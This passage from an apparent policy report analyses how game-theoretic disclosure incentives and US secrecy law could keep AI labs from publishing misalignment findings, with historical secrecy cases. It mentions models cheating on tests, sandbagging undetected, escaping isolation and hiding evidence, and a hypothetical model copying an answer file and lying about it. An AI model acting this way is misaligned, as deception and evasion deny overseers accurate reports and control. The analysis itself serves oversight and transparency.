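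Smith thinks this model suits drug companies, because clinical trials produce checkable results at times that outsiders can't predict. Safety tests at AI labs do the same. When a company publishes no risk results, customers can't tell whether it found something alarming or never looked.

Smith also points out that the same logic applies to a manager who has news but can't credibly share it. A gag rule, meaning any rule that forbids a lab to publish a result, puts the lab in that position. The calculation below is this report's own, and it uses Dye's model to estimate how much such a rule would affect labs that are not under it. The next section examines which gag rules could apply to private labs.

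Suppose every lab has a safety result between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Each lab has probability p of being free to publish and is otherwise barred from publishing. Outsiders can't tell which labs are barred. A lab that is free to publish does so if its result is better than the cutoff t, which is outsiders' estimate of a silent lab's result.

Gagged labs make up a share 1 − p of all labs, and their results average 1/2 because the gag falls on good and bad results alike. Free labs with results below t make up a share p × t of all labs, and their results average t/2. The outsiders' estimate of a silent lab is the average across both groups:

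t = [(1 − p)(1/2) + (pt)(t/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying both sides by the bottom line and collecting terms gives:

(p/2)t² + (1 − p)t − (1 − p)/2 = 0

Smith's slides contain the same equation in a more general form, but there p is the chance that a manager has no information. The equation's only solution between 0 and 1 is t = √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)). Because results are spread evenly, t is also the share of free labs that stay silent.

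| Chance that a lab is free to speak (p) | Free labs that stay silent | All labs that are silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 71% |

If the rule bars 10 labs in 100 from disclosing misalignment, about 22 of the other 90 will also choose to stay silent, so the rule silences more than twice as many labs indirectly as directly. The indirect effect is largest, relative to the number of labs barred, when few are barred. If only one lab in 100 is barred, nine others can stay silent and be mistaken for it.

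Labs can hide bad results even if no gag exists, because a lab's choice to disclose depends on what outsiders believe about silent labs. If outsiders wrongly think that one lab in ten is under a gag, labs that are free to disclose can still hide the worst 24 percent of their results. The unpublished framework for covered frontier models could have this effect even if its confidentiality terms turn out to bind only officials.

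A gag rule can also keep some findings from everyone while sending others to the government instead of the public. A lab bound by the rule may well have shared its result with the government, since the rule probably came with an agreement to do so. A lab that is free to publish but uses the rule as an excuse may have told nobody.

These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that labs care only about what outsiders think of them now, that publishing has no downside, that outsiders can verify whatever a lab publishes, and that outsiders know the odds and reason correctly from them. If publishing had a downside, more labs would stay silent. A lab that wanted a lasting reputation for honesty might publish a result below the cutoff.

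The least realistic assumption is that gags are equally likely to cover good and bad results, because officials have more reason to restrict alarming findings than reassuring ones. If gags mainly covered bad results, outsiders would think worse of silent labs, so labs that were free to disclose would have less to gain from staying silent. The rule would do less indirect damage, but it would directly block more of the findings that people need.

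It also matters that outsiders can't tell which labs are gagged. If each gagged lab could say that it was gagged without revealing its result, outsiders would know that a free lab had chosen to stay silent, and the unravelling would start again. Publishing the terms of the rule, including whom it covers, would help for the same reason. Nobody has measured p for AI labs, so the table illustrates the mechanism but can't show how large the effect is in practice.

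### When a warning speeds up a rival

In all of these models, a finding is bad news about the lab. But some findings are also good news about its progress, because only an advanced model could have done what they describe. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) begins with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The warning helped defenders, but it also showed competitors how far Anthropic had progressed.

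Sam Altman of OpenAI called the announcement "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon expanded its own programme for giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools. Ding accepts that we can't tell from the public record whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has reported that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This is evidence that labs react to hints of progress, though this hint was not a safety warning.

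In Ding's model, a lab that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability can publish a warning or stay silent. The warning prompts defenders to act, and a rival then decides whether to speed up its own research. Six numbers govern what happens:

- b is what the lab gains from warning, mainly a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, plus any outside reward.
- C is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning. Each lab's actual cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C.
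- K_H is what an advanced lab loses if the rival speeds up.
- K_L is the smaller loss to a lab that is less advanced.
- q is the share of labs with a finding that are advanced.
- u is how likely the rival must think it is that the lab is advanced before speeding up is worthwhile.

If q is no greater than u, the rival never speeds up, and every lab whose cost is below b issues a warning. If q is greater than u, the rival can't ignore every warning, because advanced labs would then warn as often as others, and a warning would be a good enough sign of progress to justify speeding up. When b is modest, the rival can't always speed up either, because so many advanced labs would stay silent that too few warnings would come from advanced labs to justify it. The rival therefore speeds up after a warning with probability x, which is set so that its belief that the lab is advanced, given a warning,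 is exactly u. Advanced labs stay silent more often than others because they have more to lose if the rival speeds up.

The following example is this report's own calculation from Ding's formulas. Take q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_L = 1, K_H = 3, b = 2 and C = 10. Advanced labs report a share (2 − 3x)/10 of their findings, and other labs report (2 − x)/10. For the rival to believe that a lab issuing a warning has a 0.4 chance of being advanced, x must satisfy:

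0.6(2 − 3x) ÷ [0.6(2 − 3x) + 0.4(2 − x)] = 0.4

The solution is x = 0.43. Advanced labs therefore report 7.0 percent of their findings, and other labs report 15.7 percent. If the rival never reacted, both kinds of lab would report 20 percent.

Treating frontier models as national assets could change several of these numbers. If officials reward the leading lab, a lab loses more when a rival catches up, so both K values rise. If officials already arrange defensive work privately, a public warning achieves less, so b falls. If lawyers and security staff must check each warning, C rises.

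| Case | Rival speeds up after a warning | Advanced labs report | Other labs report | Silence by every lab also possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 43% | 7.0% | 15.7% | No |
| Both K values doubled | 22% | 7.0% | 15.7% | Yes |
| b halved | 22% | 3.5% | 7.8% | Yes |
| C doubled | 43% | 3.5% | 7.8% | No |

Doubling the losses from a rival's pursuit doesn't change the reporting rates, because the rival speeds up half as often and a lab's expected loss from warning stays the same. Halving the benefit or doubling the maximum cost halves both rates, so in this model extra paperwork reduces reporting more than the fear of losing a technological race does.

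However, higher stakes allow another equilibrium (a stable pattern of behaviour) in which no lab ever warns. It becomes possible whenever b is no greater than K_L, and that condition also holds when b is halved. If everyone expects silence, the rival may assume that any lab that warns is advanced, in which case the rival will certainly speed up. Fear of that response keeps every lab quiet.

Ding doubts that this silence would last. A less advanced lab loses less from pursuit, so it would be willing to give a warning in a wider range of circumstances. A rival that reasoned this way would attribute an unexpected warning to a less advanced lab and would not speed up, which would make it safe to warn. The silent equilibrium therefore fails a test that game theorists call Criterion D1, although it passes a weaker test called the Intuitive Criterion. But executives under pressure may not reason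 like game theorists, and a group of labs that has got used to silence could stay silent for a long time.

Rewarding labs for warning can make an accident more likely. Ding shows that if a lab's only gain from warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, its voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, because otherwise the lab wouldn't accept what it loses by warning. An outside reward removes that guarantee. In Ding's numerical example, using rewards to raise b from 4 to 7 turns a small fall in accident risk into a larger rise, because the rival speeds up after every warning instead of after 61 percent of them.

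### A private channel beside the public one

Ding also lets the lab report confidentially to defenders without the rival finding out. In the outcome Ding focuses on, this option increases public disclosure, even though it gives the lab an alternative to publishing.

In Ding's example, a public warning is worth 4 to the lab and a confidential report 3.75, because a confidential report reaches fewer defenders. Adding the confidential channel cuts the rival's chance of speeding up after a public warning from 61 percent to about 8 percent. Advanced labs go from reporting 18 percent of their findings, all publicly, to reporting 31 percent, about 21 percent publicly and the rest confidentially. Other labs still report only publicly, but their rate rises from 28 to 33 percent. The channel also makes the warnings more than six times as effective at reducing accident risk.

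If that result held for misalignment, government reporting channels would not displace public disclosure at all. But the result depends on a public warning being worth more to the lab than a private one. If a government thanked labs for private reports and punished them for public ones, private reports would be worth more. No lab in the model would then have a reason to go public, since a private report would also not alert the rival.

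Ding notes in passing that even without such pressure, there is another equilibrium, in which labs send every report through the confidential channel and publish none. This can happen whenever the gap between the value of a public and a private report is no greater than K_L. In Ding's example the gap is 0.25 and K_L is 1, so with the same numbers labs could publish either more warnings or none. Ding's model doesn't determine which would happen. Habit and official expectations might determine it, and treating AI models as national assets influences both.

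Labs also have good reasons to tell defenders before everyone else. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between attackers and defenders who use the same AI model to find software flaws. Defenders need longer because they have to test a patch and wait for users to install it, so releasing the model to them first protects more software than releasing it to everyone at once. That argument is about access to models, not disclosure of misalignment. When a lab finds misalignment, the people who need to act include customers and other labs, so a short delay while the lab fixes a dangerous fault is easier to justify than keeping the finding private indefinitely.

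### How far the rival model fits misalignment

Ding's model is about dangerous capabilities, so it fits misalignment only in part. It assumes that more advanced labs are more likely to have a finding to disclose, and that a rival learns something about a lab's progress from the disclosure. OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected fits fairly well, because a weaker model might not be able to do that. But much misalignment doesn't require an advanced model. Models of very different abilities commonly cheat on coding tests, for example, so a rival that reads about it learns little about who is ahead. In Ding's model, q may then be no greater than u, in which case the rival won't react.

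The model also leaves out the embarrassment of a misalignment finding. Some customers will want a product more after its lab announces a dangerous capability, because the announcement shows that the product is powerful, but a lab that announces that its model lies to users is admitting a defect. Verrecchia's and Dye's models describe this embarrassment better, though they don't cover the risk that rivals speed up. Disclosing an incident that shows both skill and disobedience, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, carries both risks.

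A government that treats powerful models as national assets may increase the reward for announcing dangerous capabilities, because officials learn from the announcement that the lab has something they want. It doesn't reward the lab for announcing that the same model ignores instructions. Labs could then publish more about what their models can do and less about whether they follow instructions.

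### What could increase disclosure

The remaining premise, that nothing offsets the harm to a lab from disclosing, is the weakest of the three. Smith cites a 2020 study by Jeremy Bertomeu, Iván Marinovic and a co-author, which found that managers forecast bad earnings more often than voluntary disclosure models could explain. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear lawsuits if they are slow to reveal problems. Both motives apply to labs, and the frankness of some system cards suggests that reputation matters to them.

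The reputational benefit of disclosing misalignment publicly depends on whose trust the lab wants. A company that sells to businesses and the public gains from a general reputation for honesty. If it comes to depend on a few government customers, it can earn their trust by being candid with them in private, and it gains less from public disclosure. Private candour offsets the suppression of findings but doesn't prevent disclosure from shifting from the public to officials. A legal duty to report to officials would have the same effect.

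Government testing could affect publication more directly. In Dye's model, firms can withhold information because outsiders don't know whether they have any to report. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. Similarly, if the public knew that government testers had spent a month with a model, a lab that then published nothing would look as if it had something to hide, even if the testers never published their findings.

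By the same reasoning, outside assessors provide some useful information even if they announce only who they reviewed and when. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reasonably objects that such an announcement doesn't tell the public what the assessors found or whether the lab fixed it. But the public can still infer that findings probably exist. The exit clause could work similarly if the public learned that the developer had used it, because blocking a report would then be a bad sign in itself. The effect would be weaker if people suspected that the government, rather than the lab, had asked to block the report.

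The United States currently gives up most of this advantage by keeping the framework secret. Outsiders often can't tell whether the government has tested a particular model, so they have little reason to ask what the testers found.

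## Classification law and its reach over private labs

US law gives officials no general power to stop a lab from publishing what it learns by testing its own model at its own expense. But officials can restrict what the government's own testers find, and a lab can agree not to publish. The relevant legal instruments are the executive order on classification, the Atomic Energy Act, secrecy orders on patent applications, export controls, and agreements between a lab and the government. The agreements are the most likely to keep a misalignment finding from the public, because the parties can write them to cover almost anything.

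### What the classification order covers

Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, still sets the rules for classifying national security information. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, issued new appeal procedures under the order on 17 August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

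The text of the order, which appears in the Obama White House's *21st Century Government*, sets four conditions for classifying anything:

1. An official with classification authority makes the decision.
2. The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories.
4. The official expects that unauthorised release would damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

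The categories of information that can be classified are too broad to protect a lab much. They include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. Evidence that a model on a military network doesn't follow its instructions could fit either category.

The second condition does protect labs. When a lab's staff test its own model on its own computers without a government contract, the government neither produces nor controls the result. The order doesn't define "control", so there is some room to read it aggressively, but a president generally needs authority from Congress to impose secrecy on private citizens. Lauren Harper notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* that executive orders govern classification almost exclusively, with nuclear weapons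 information the main exception. A president could therefore rewrite the order at any time, but probably couldn't use it to impose secrecy on private research.

Section 1.7 forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or administrative error, to spare a person or organisation embarrassment, or to restrain competition. It also forbids them to classify basic research that has no clear connection to national security. An agency therefore can't lawfully classify a finding just because it would embarrass the lab or the agency that bought the model. But the ban on classifying information to avoid embarrassment depends on the official's motive. An official who sincerely fears that an enemy could exploit a flaw may classify evidence of it even if the evidence is also embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to the decision.

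The order's penalties are administrative. Government employees, contractors, licensees and grantees who reveal classified information can face a reprimand, suspension without pay or loss of access to secrets. Officials who classify information improperly can face the same penalties. Criminal penalties come from other laws, chiefly the Espionage Act of 1917, which allows up to ten years in prison for revealing national defence information. Courts have generally read that law as covering information that the government itself closely guards, so it is hard to apply to a lab's private test results.

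People with authorised access to a secret, including those outside the agency that classified it, can challenge its classification. Under the order, they are "encouraged and expected" to do so when they think a classification is improper. They start with the agency and can then appeal to a panel of senior officials from several departments, whose decisions only the president can overturn. According to ISOO, more than 1,200 appeals were waiting in August 2026, over half of them because an agency had missed its own deadline. Classification lasts ten years by default, and few models stay in use that long, so a lab whose appeal is delayed could win after everyone has stopped using the model.

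### How government testing or funding changes the answer

Government involvement can bring a finding under the order in several ways. If testers at the NSA run a model and record it lying, the government has produced that evidence. If an agency pays the lab or an outside evaluator to run the test, they have produced the evidence "for" the government. Government funding doesn't automatically bring the lab's other work under the order. A lab that sells a model to the Pentagon still owns the results of tests it runs for its commercial customers.

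Section 1.3 also requires contractors, licensees and grantees to protect any information they create that they believe requires classification. They must send it promptly to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A lab with a defence contract could therefore have to hold back a finding for a month. Because the duty depends on the lab's own belief, a lab with cautious lawyers could submit a finding for review that another lab would publish.

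Confidential reporting is less risky than it might seem. Suppose a lab discovers that its model cheats on tests and sends a copy of the evidence to an agency. The agency controls its copy and may be able to classify it. But the lab produced the original before the government was involved, and handing over a copy doesn't change that. The order doesn't address this case directly, but the natural reading is that the lab can still publish its own evidence unless it has promised otherwise. A lab that wants to preserve that freedom should keep dated records of what it knew before it spoke to officials.

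Anyone who summarises or paraphrases classified material must carry its markings into the new text, a process called derivative classification. According to Harper, officials reported 58,501 original decisions to classify and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures. A single decision to classify a benchmark could cover every email and slide in which the lab's staff discuss their model's results on it.

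### Nuclear data that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act doesn't have the ownership condition that protects labs under the executive order. It covers data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy. This data is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen with no access to government files, so lawyers call it "born secret".

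The best-known test of the doctrine is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had figured out much of how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print his article. A federal judge blocked publication in March, reasoning that wrongly delaying an article did less damage than wrongly helping another country build a hydrogen bomb. While the magazine's appeal was pending, a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case that September, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court has ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional.

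Someone who reveals this kind of data with reason to believe that doing so will harm the United States or help a foreign country faces up to ten years in prison, or life if they intended that result. A publisher can fight an injunction in court or ask the Energy Department to declassify the data.

Misalignment findings rarely contain nuclear data, but one would if a model ignored its limits during a test and produced a workable nuclear weapon design. The lab could report that the model had disobeyed but would have to leave out the design, and perhaps the prompts that led to it. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, making certain facts about powerful models secret from creation. Labs would then lose the main protection they have now, because it would no longer matter who had produced a finding.

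### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can also impose secrecy on a private company that has never dealt with the government, but only after the company applies for a patent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies under the current text, *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts up to a year, but agencies can renew it repeatedly.

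In *Invention Secrecy Activity*, Steven Aftergood, a researcher on government secrecy, reproduces Patent Office figures showing that new secrecy orders rose from 45 in fiscal year 2020 to 356 in fiscal year 2024. The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the 356. The NSA requested two, its only ones in those five years.

There were 6,471 patent secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. In *Your patent sucks* (2026), patent attorney Steve Hansen gives a more recent total of 6,543 and says that only 18 orders in fiscal year 2025 went to inventors with no government ties, up from none the year before. The growth seems to come mainly from military research, so it is poor evidence that the government is imposing secrecy on private companies more often.

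Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly and wilfully breaks a secrecy order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. An inventor can ask the Patent Office to lift or loosen an order, but the office forwards the request to the defence agency, which decides, according to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The inventor can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

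Under the U.S. Code, an agency that can't reach a full settlement with an inventor may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair compensation, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Hansen points out that losses are hard to prove for an invention that never reached the market.

The Act usually doesn't apply to a misalignment finding, because a finding isn't an invention. In *Halpern v. United States*, the appeals court said a fundamental purpose of the Act is to prevent the spread of information in patent applications. But a lab might try to patent a tool that detects when a model is underperforming on purpose. A secrecy order would cover the tool and "material information" about it, which could include the experiments that showed the model underperforming. The lab can avoid this by publishing the finding before it files, or by not seeking a patent.

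### Export controls and published research

Export law can restrict a lab's own research even without a patent application or government contract. *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991) explains that State and Commerce department export rules govern technical data in forms other than patent applications, such as technical publications and software. These rules apply when a lab releases controlled technology to another country or to a foreign national anywhere.

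The Commerce Department exempts information that is available to the public without restrictions. Without this exemption, these rules would amount to a licensing system for technical writing, covering everything a company put on its website. The department separately exempts the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. That second exemption doesn't cover work for which the researchers have accepted secrecy for commercial or national security reasons.

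A lab that agrees to keep some results confidential could need a licence to discuss them with foreign colleagues, even though it would not have needed one if it had planned to publish them. The agreement would then make it harder for the lab's own staff to study the problem.

The State Department's rules for military technology are more restrictive. The department has argued in the past that people need approval before they make controlled military data public for the first time. This could affect a lab that adapts a model for a weapons system and discovers that the model picks targets deceptively. The rules would not normally cover the same lab's findings about its commercial chatbot.

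A wilful violation of the Commerce Department's rules can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, the heaviest penalty a lab would plausibly face for publishing. A lab can apply for a licence or appeal within the department, but Congress has exempted most of the department's decisions under these rules from the usual court review of agency decisions, though constitutional challenges are still possible.

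Few misalignment findings contain anything that these rules control. Reporting that a model lied about completing a task doesn't help anyone build the model. A complete transcript of a model breaking into a company is more sensitive because it could include working attack code, although the Commerce rules make allowances for reporting software flaws and responding to cyberattacks. A lab can usually describe what the model did without publishing the code.

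### Agreements with the government

A lab that signs an agreement with the government can give up rights that the government could not otherwise take from it, and early-access agreements under Executive Order 14409 could have this effect. When the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reviewed the order in June, the details of its confidentiality terms were still open to negotiation, and the firm advised developers to examine them before taking part. According to the law firm Cooley's guide, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models, Advances Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the order itself creates no new civil liability. Any penalty for speaking would have to come from the agreement or from another law.

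An agreement with the government takes effect when the lab signs it, and it could cover every result from a joint test, classified or not. Defence contracts often contain their own publication clauses. If the lab breaks the agreement, the government might sue for damages or an injunction, cancel a contract, or stop sharing information. The lab can negotiate before signing, and afterwards it can ask a court to interpret the terms. It can't count on the classification appeals process, which doesn't cover documents that someone must submit for review under an approved nondisclosure agreement.

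Courts have enforced promises to submit writing for government review before publishing it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without getting the agency review that his employment agreement required. The government didn't argue that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court still let it take his profits. An AI company has more bargaining power than a new CIA recruit, and a court might treat a commercial agreement differently. But the case shows that publishing only unclassified facts isn't a complete defence for someone who has promised to submit them for review first.

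Agreements are better suited to covering misalignment findings than the other four instruments because they don't depend on whether a finding concerns a weapon, an invention or a controlled technology. They can also protect disclosure, since a lab could insist on a clause that keeps it free to publish its own test results, including results on problems the government's testers also found.

### A worked example

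Suppose a lab gives the NSA early access to a model, and the agency runs its classified benchmark of hacking skills. During one task, the model finds an answer file that the testers left on the server by mistake. It copies the answer and reports that it found the flaw by analysing the software. The benchmark isn't designed to detect deception, but a tester notices it. The agency describes the episode to two lab employees with security clearances. The lab has no other contract with the agency.

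| Information | Can the lab publish it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's tasks and scoring | No | The government produced and classified them |
| The model's score and the transcript | Not without approval | Government testers produced them |
| The fact that the NSA tested the model | Only if neither a marking nor the agreement forbids it | The order doesn't make every such test secret |
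| Similar lies that the lab recorded before the briefing | Yes, unless the agreement covers them | The lab produced them for its own purposes |
| New tests that the two employees design to reproduce the lie | Not safely | The tests could reveal what the briefing contained |
| New tests by colleagues who know nothing of the briefing | Probably | The lab produced them without using classified information |

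The lab might be able to publish more than the second row implies. Officials have to mark which portions of a document are classified, and where feasible they should put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum. The sentence "the model copied an answer and lied about it" might therefore be unclassified even though the task and transcript are classified. The lab should first ask the agency whether it is. If the agency agrees that the sentence is unclassified, the lab can publish it as long as its access agreement allows that.

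If the agency refuses, the two employees can challenge the decision, but they can't tell most of their colleagues what they are challenging. They could also encourage the lab to run a broad set of deception tests on all its models, using staff who haven't heard about the episode. If those tests caught the model taking credit for copied answers, the lab could publish the result with its own transcripts and error rates. The agency might object that the briefing had prompted the search, but that objection would be weaker if the lab already ran such tests on every model.

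Even this leaves the public knowing less than the lab. The model might lie in one in a thousand of the lab's own tests but in one in ten of the harder government tasks. Publishing only the first figure would make the problem look minor, and the lab couldn't explain why the figure was misleading. The lab should at least drop any claim that the model rarely deceives people, because no secrecy rule requires a company to publish reassurances it knows are wrong.

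The restrictions would also affect other labs, because the two employees couldn't warn a rival unless its staff had clearances and officials approved.

### Limits on prior restraint

A government order that forbids someone to publish is a prior restraint, and American courts are more suspicious of these than of almost any other limit on speech. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 for the newspapers. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, thought that publishing some of the material would harm the national interest, but he voted to allow it because he wasn't convinced that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

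A lab's finding that its model cheats on coding tests would almost certainly pass that legal test, as would most accounts of a model deceiving its users. The government would have a better case against publishing working code that a disobedient model had written to attack the power grid, as it did against the hydrogen bomb article. The judge in the *Progressive* case accepted that the Pentagon Papers were largely historical and saw the bomb design as a different kind of danger. A court could similarly distinguish the attack code from the news that the model had disobeyed.

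Technical writing also has some protection. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish his encryption source code, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the export rules on such code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding, and the government relaxed its rules. Secrecy orders on private inventors may be open to a similar challenge, but the Federation of American Scientists (2013), a nonprofit that tracked the orders, knew of no one who had brought one.

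These protections have limits. They are much weaker for secrets that the government shared in confidence, or for speech that a company has agreed to submit for review. They don't prevent prosecution after publication. They also don't stop officials from putting pressure on a lab in other ways, such as cancelling a contract or imposing an export control. If officials did this to punish the lab for what it had published, the lab could sue for retaliation. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court also ruled that the First Amendment bars officials from using informal threats to suppress books. But lawsuits are slow, and the June 2026 export controls took effect within hours.

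### Legal bars and caution

The law permits labs to publish more than a cautious lawyer might advise. For example, a lab might have a defence contract, many foreign employees and a model in the government's early-access programme. If that model breaks out of its isolated environment during an internal test and hides the evidence, the lawyer has to ask whether the transcript contains controlled technical data, whether the defence contract covers the work, and whether the access agreement applies. The answer to each question may well be no, but the lawyer might still advise waiting, because a mistake could lead to prosecution or the loss of a customer and nobody outside the lab will notice a delay.

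That delay reflects caution rather than a legal bar, even if the lab describes it as a legal bar. If publication were barred, the lab should be able to identify the classification marking, order or clause in an agreement that forbids it, rather than only a risk. The remedies also differ, because officials can reduce caution just by explaining what the existing rules cover, while removing a legal bar means changing a rule or an agreement.

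Labs become more cautious about disclosure when the criteria for secrecy are themselves secret. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the government hadn't released the criteria for patent secrecy orders, so the public couldn't know the orders' scope. Likewise, a lab deciding whether to join the unpublished framework for covered frontier models may not know what it would have to keep secret.

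A contractor that asks an agency whether it can publish a finding may get permission, but it also invites the agency to classify the finding. If the framework doesn't restrict what labs say about their own tests, officials could say so publicly, which would remove the need to ask without revealing anything about the benchmark.

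## Safety failures that states hid in strategic programmes

US officials are not allowed to classify information to hide a mistake, but outsiders rarely learn why an official kept something secret. In a few cases the files have since come out, so readers can compare them with the reasons officials gave at the time. In two American cases, one British case and one Soviet case, governments hid safety failures at least partly to protect themselves. In the Soviet case, a reactor's operators did not know that its emergency shutdown could cause a power surge. These cases are a poor guide to how often governments hide safety failures, and they offer only limited evidence about private AI labs.

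### The B-29 crash report

On 6 October 1948 an American B-29 bomber was testing secret electronic equipment when an engine caught fire. The plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the 13 people on board, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

The Air Force at first refused to release the report because of a regulation that kept such reports inside the chain of command. After a judge rejected that argument, the Air Force secretary, Thomas Finletter, formally objected for the first time that the plane had been on a secret mission. The Air Force's chief lawyer swore that releasing the report would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. The judge then ordered the government to hand over the report so the court could check it for secrets. The government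 refused, so the judge treated its negligence as proved and ruled for the widows.

The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that ruling in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), although the justices had not seen the report either. The decision established the modern state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosing it would expose military secrets. If a court is satisfied that such secrets are at stake, the other side can't get the evidence, no matter how badly they need it. The justices thought the widows should have accepted an offer to question the three surviving crew members. The widows then settled for about $50,000 less than the lower courts had awarded them, according to Inside the Air Force (2003).

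In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father died in the crash, discovered that the government had declassified the report. According to *Court will not revisit state secrets ruling based on false record*, an article from the press freedom group RCFP, the report showed that the base commander, mechanics and crew had all made errors, and that the secret project had nothing to do with the crash.

The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against them in *Herring v. United States* (2005). The judges held that the Air Force's statements could be read as covering the workings of the B-29 as well as the equipment on board, and that they were truthful on that reading. They added that the report named the electronics squadron running the project and gave the altitude the mission required, and that a Soviet spy might have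 valued details that now look trivial. Louis Fisher maintains in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege* that the executive branch misled the courts.

The 2005 ruling found no proof that anyone had lied under oath, but it did not decide that the whole report needed to stay secret. The Air Force could have blacked out the squadron's name and the altitude and still told the widows about the errors. It raised the secret mission only after its first argument had failed. No document proves that Finletter wanted to hide negligence, but withholding the whole report did hide it. The Air Force could learn from the errors without the widows, the courts or the public knowing about them. The case also established a rule that lets the government win such disputes without any judge reading the evidence.

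### The Windscale fire

In October 1957 a reactor core caught fire at Windscale, in north-west England, and released radioactive material over two days. Sir William Penney, a leader of Britain's nuclear weapons programme, headed the inquiry. His committee interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits in nine days, according to the abstract of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. The public could not read the full report until January 1988.

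The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had just returned from Washington after repairing relations damaged by the Suez crisis of 1956. Daxue Sun describes him wondering that night whether to publish Penney's report, which revealed that making material for a megaton bomb had fuelled the fire. American law then severely restricted sharing nuclear weapons information, and President Dwight Eisenhower had agreed to ask Congress to relax it. In his diary, Macmillan admired the report's honesty but feared that publishing it would put Congress's consent at risk. Wikipedia's *Windscale fire* also gives fear of harming nuclear relations with the United States as his motive. Congress changed the law in 1958.

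Macmillan did not mention this worry to Parliament. He promised the "fullest possible information" on 8 November (Hansard, 1957) and published what he called a less technical version of the report. He said there was no evidence that the accident had significantly harmed anyone, and that it had no bearing on the safety of the civil power stations Britain was building. One MP reminded him that those stations could be valuable exports.

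Ministers and the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site, therefore knew more than Parliament, the public or Congress. Some of what they withheld was a real secret, since details of the reactor's contents could have helped other countries understand Britain's bomb programme. But Macmillan openly called Windscale a military installation, and he privately worried that the Americans would think less of British competence.

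It is hard to establish how much harm withholding the report did. People knew about the fire, and Macmillan admitted deficiencies in the Authority's organisation. He asked the industrialist Sir Alexander Fleck to chair three committees on the technical and organisational lessons, and the government later published their reports. The people running Britain's reactors could therefore learn from the accident. But outside scientists had to wait 30 years to compare the official account with the original report. When an MP asked for a completely independent committee to investigate any future accident, Macmillan replied that all the real experts worked for the Authority in one way or another.

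### What reactor operators did not know

The RBMK was a large Soviet power reactor cooled by boiling water. Under some conditions, extra steam in the core sped up the nuclear reaction, which produced still more steam. The control rods, which were meant to slow the reaction, took 18 seconds to insert fully. Each rod also had a graphite section below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully withdrawn rod moved down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and could briefly increase the power there.

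The steam problem contributed to an accident at the first Leningrad unit on 30 November 1975, which released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. In 1976 a commission set up by the ministry responsible for the reactor's design understood that the design was at fault, and the institute overseeing the science called for a faster emergency shutdown system. But nobody told the people in charge of running RBMK plants the real cause. These findings come from a 1991 Soviet commission. Its report appears in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, in which advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their earlier account of the disaster.

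After the Leningrad accident, a new rule required operators to shut the reactor down if the control rods still in the core fell below the equivalent of 15 full rods. According to Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the limit was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core. They didn't know that too few rods also made the steam problem worse and could make an emergency shutdown dangerous.

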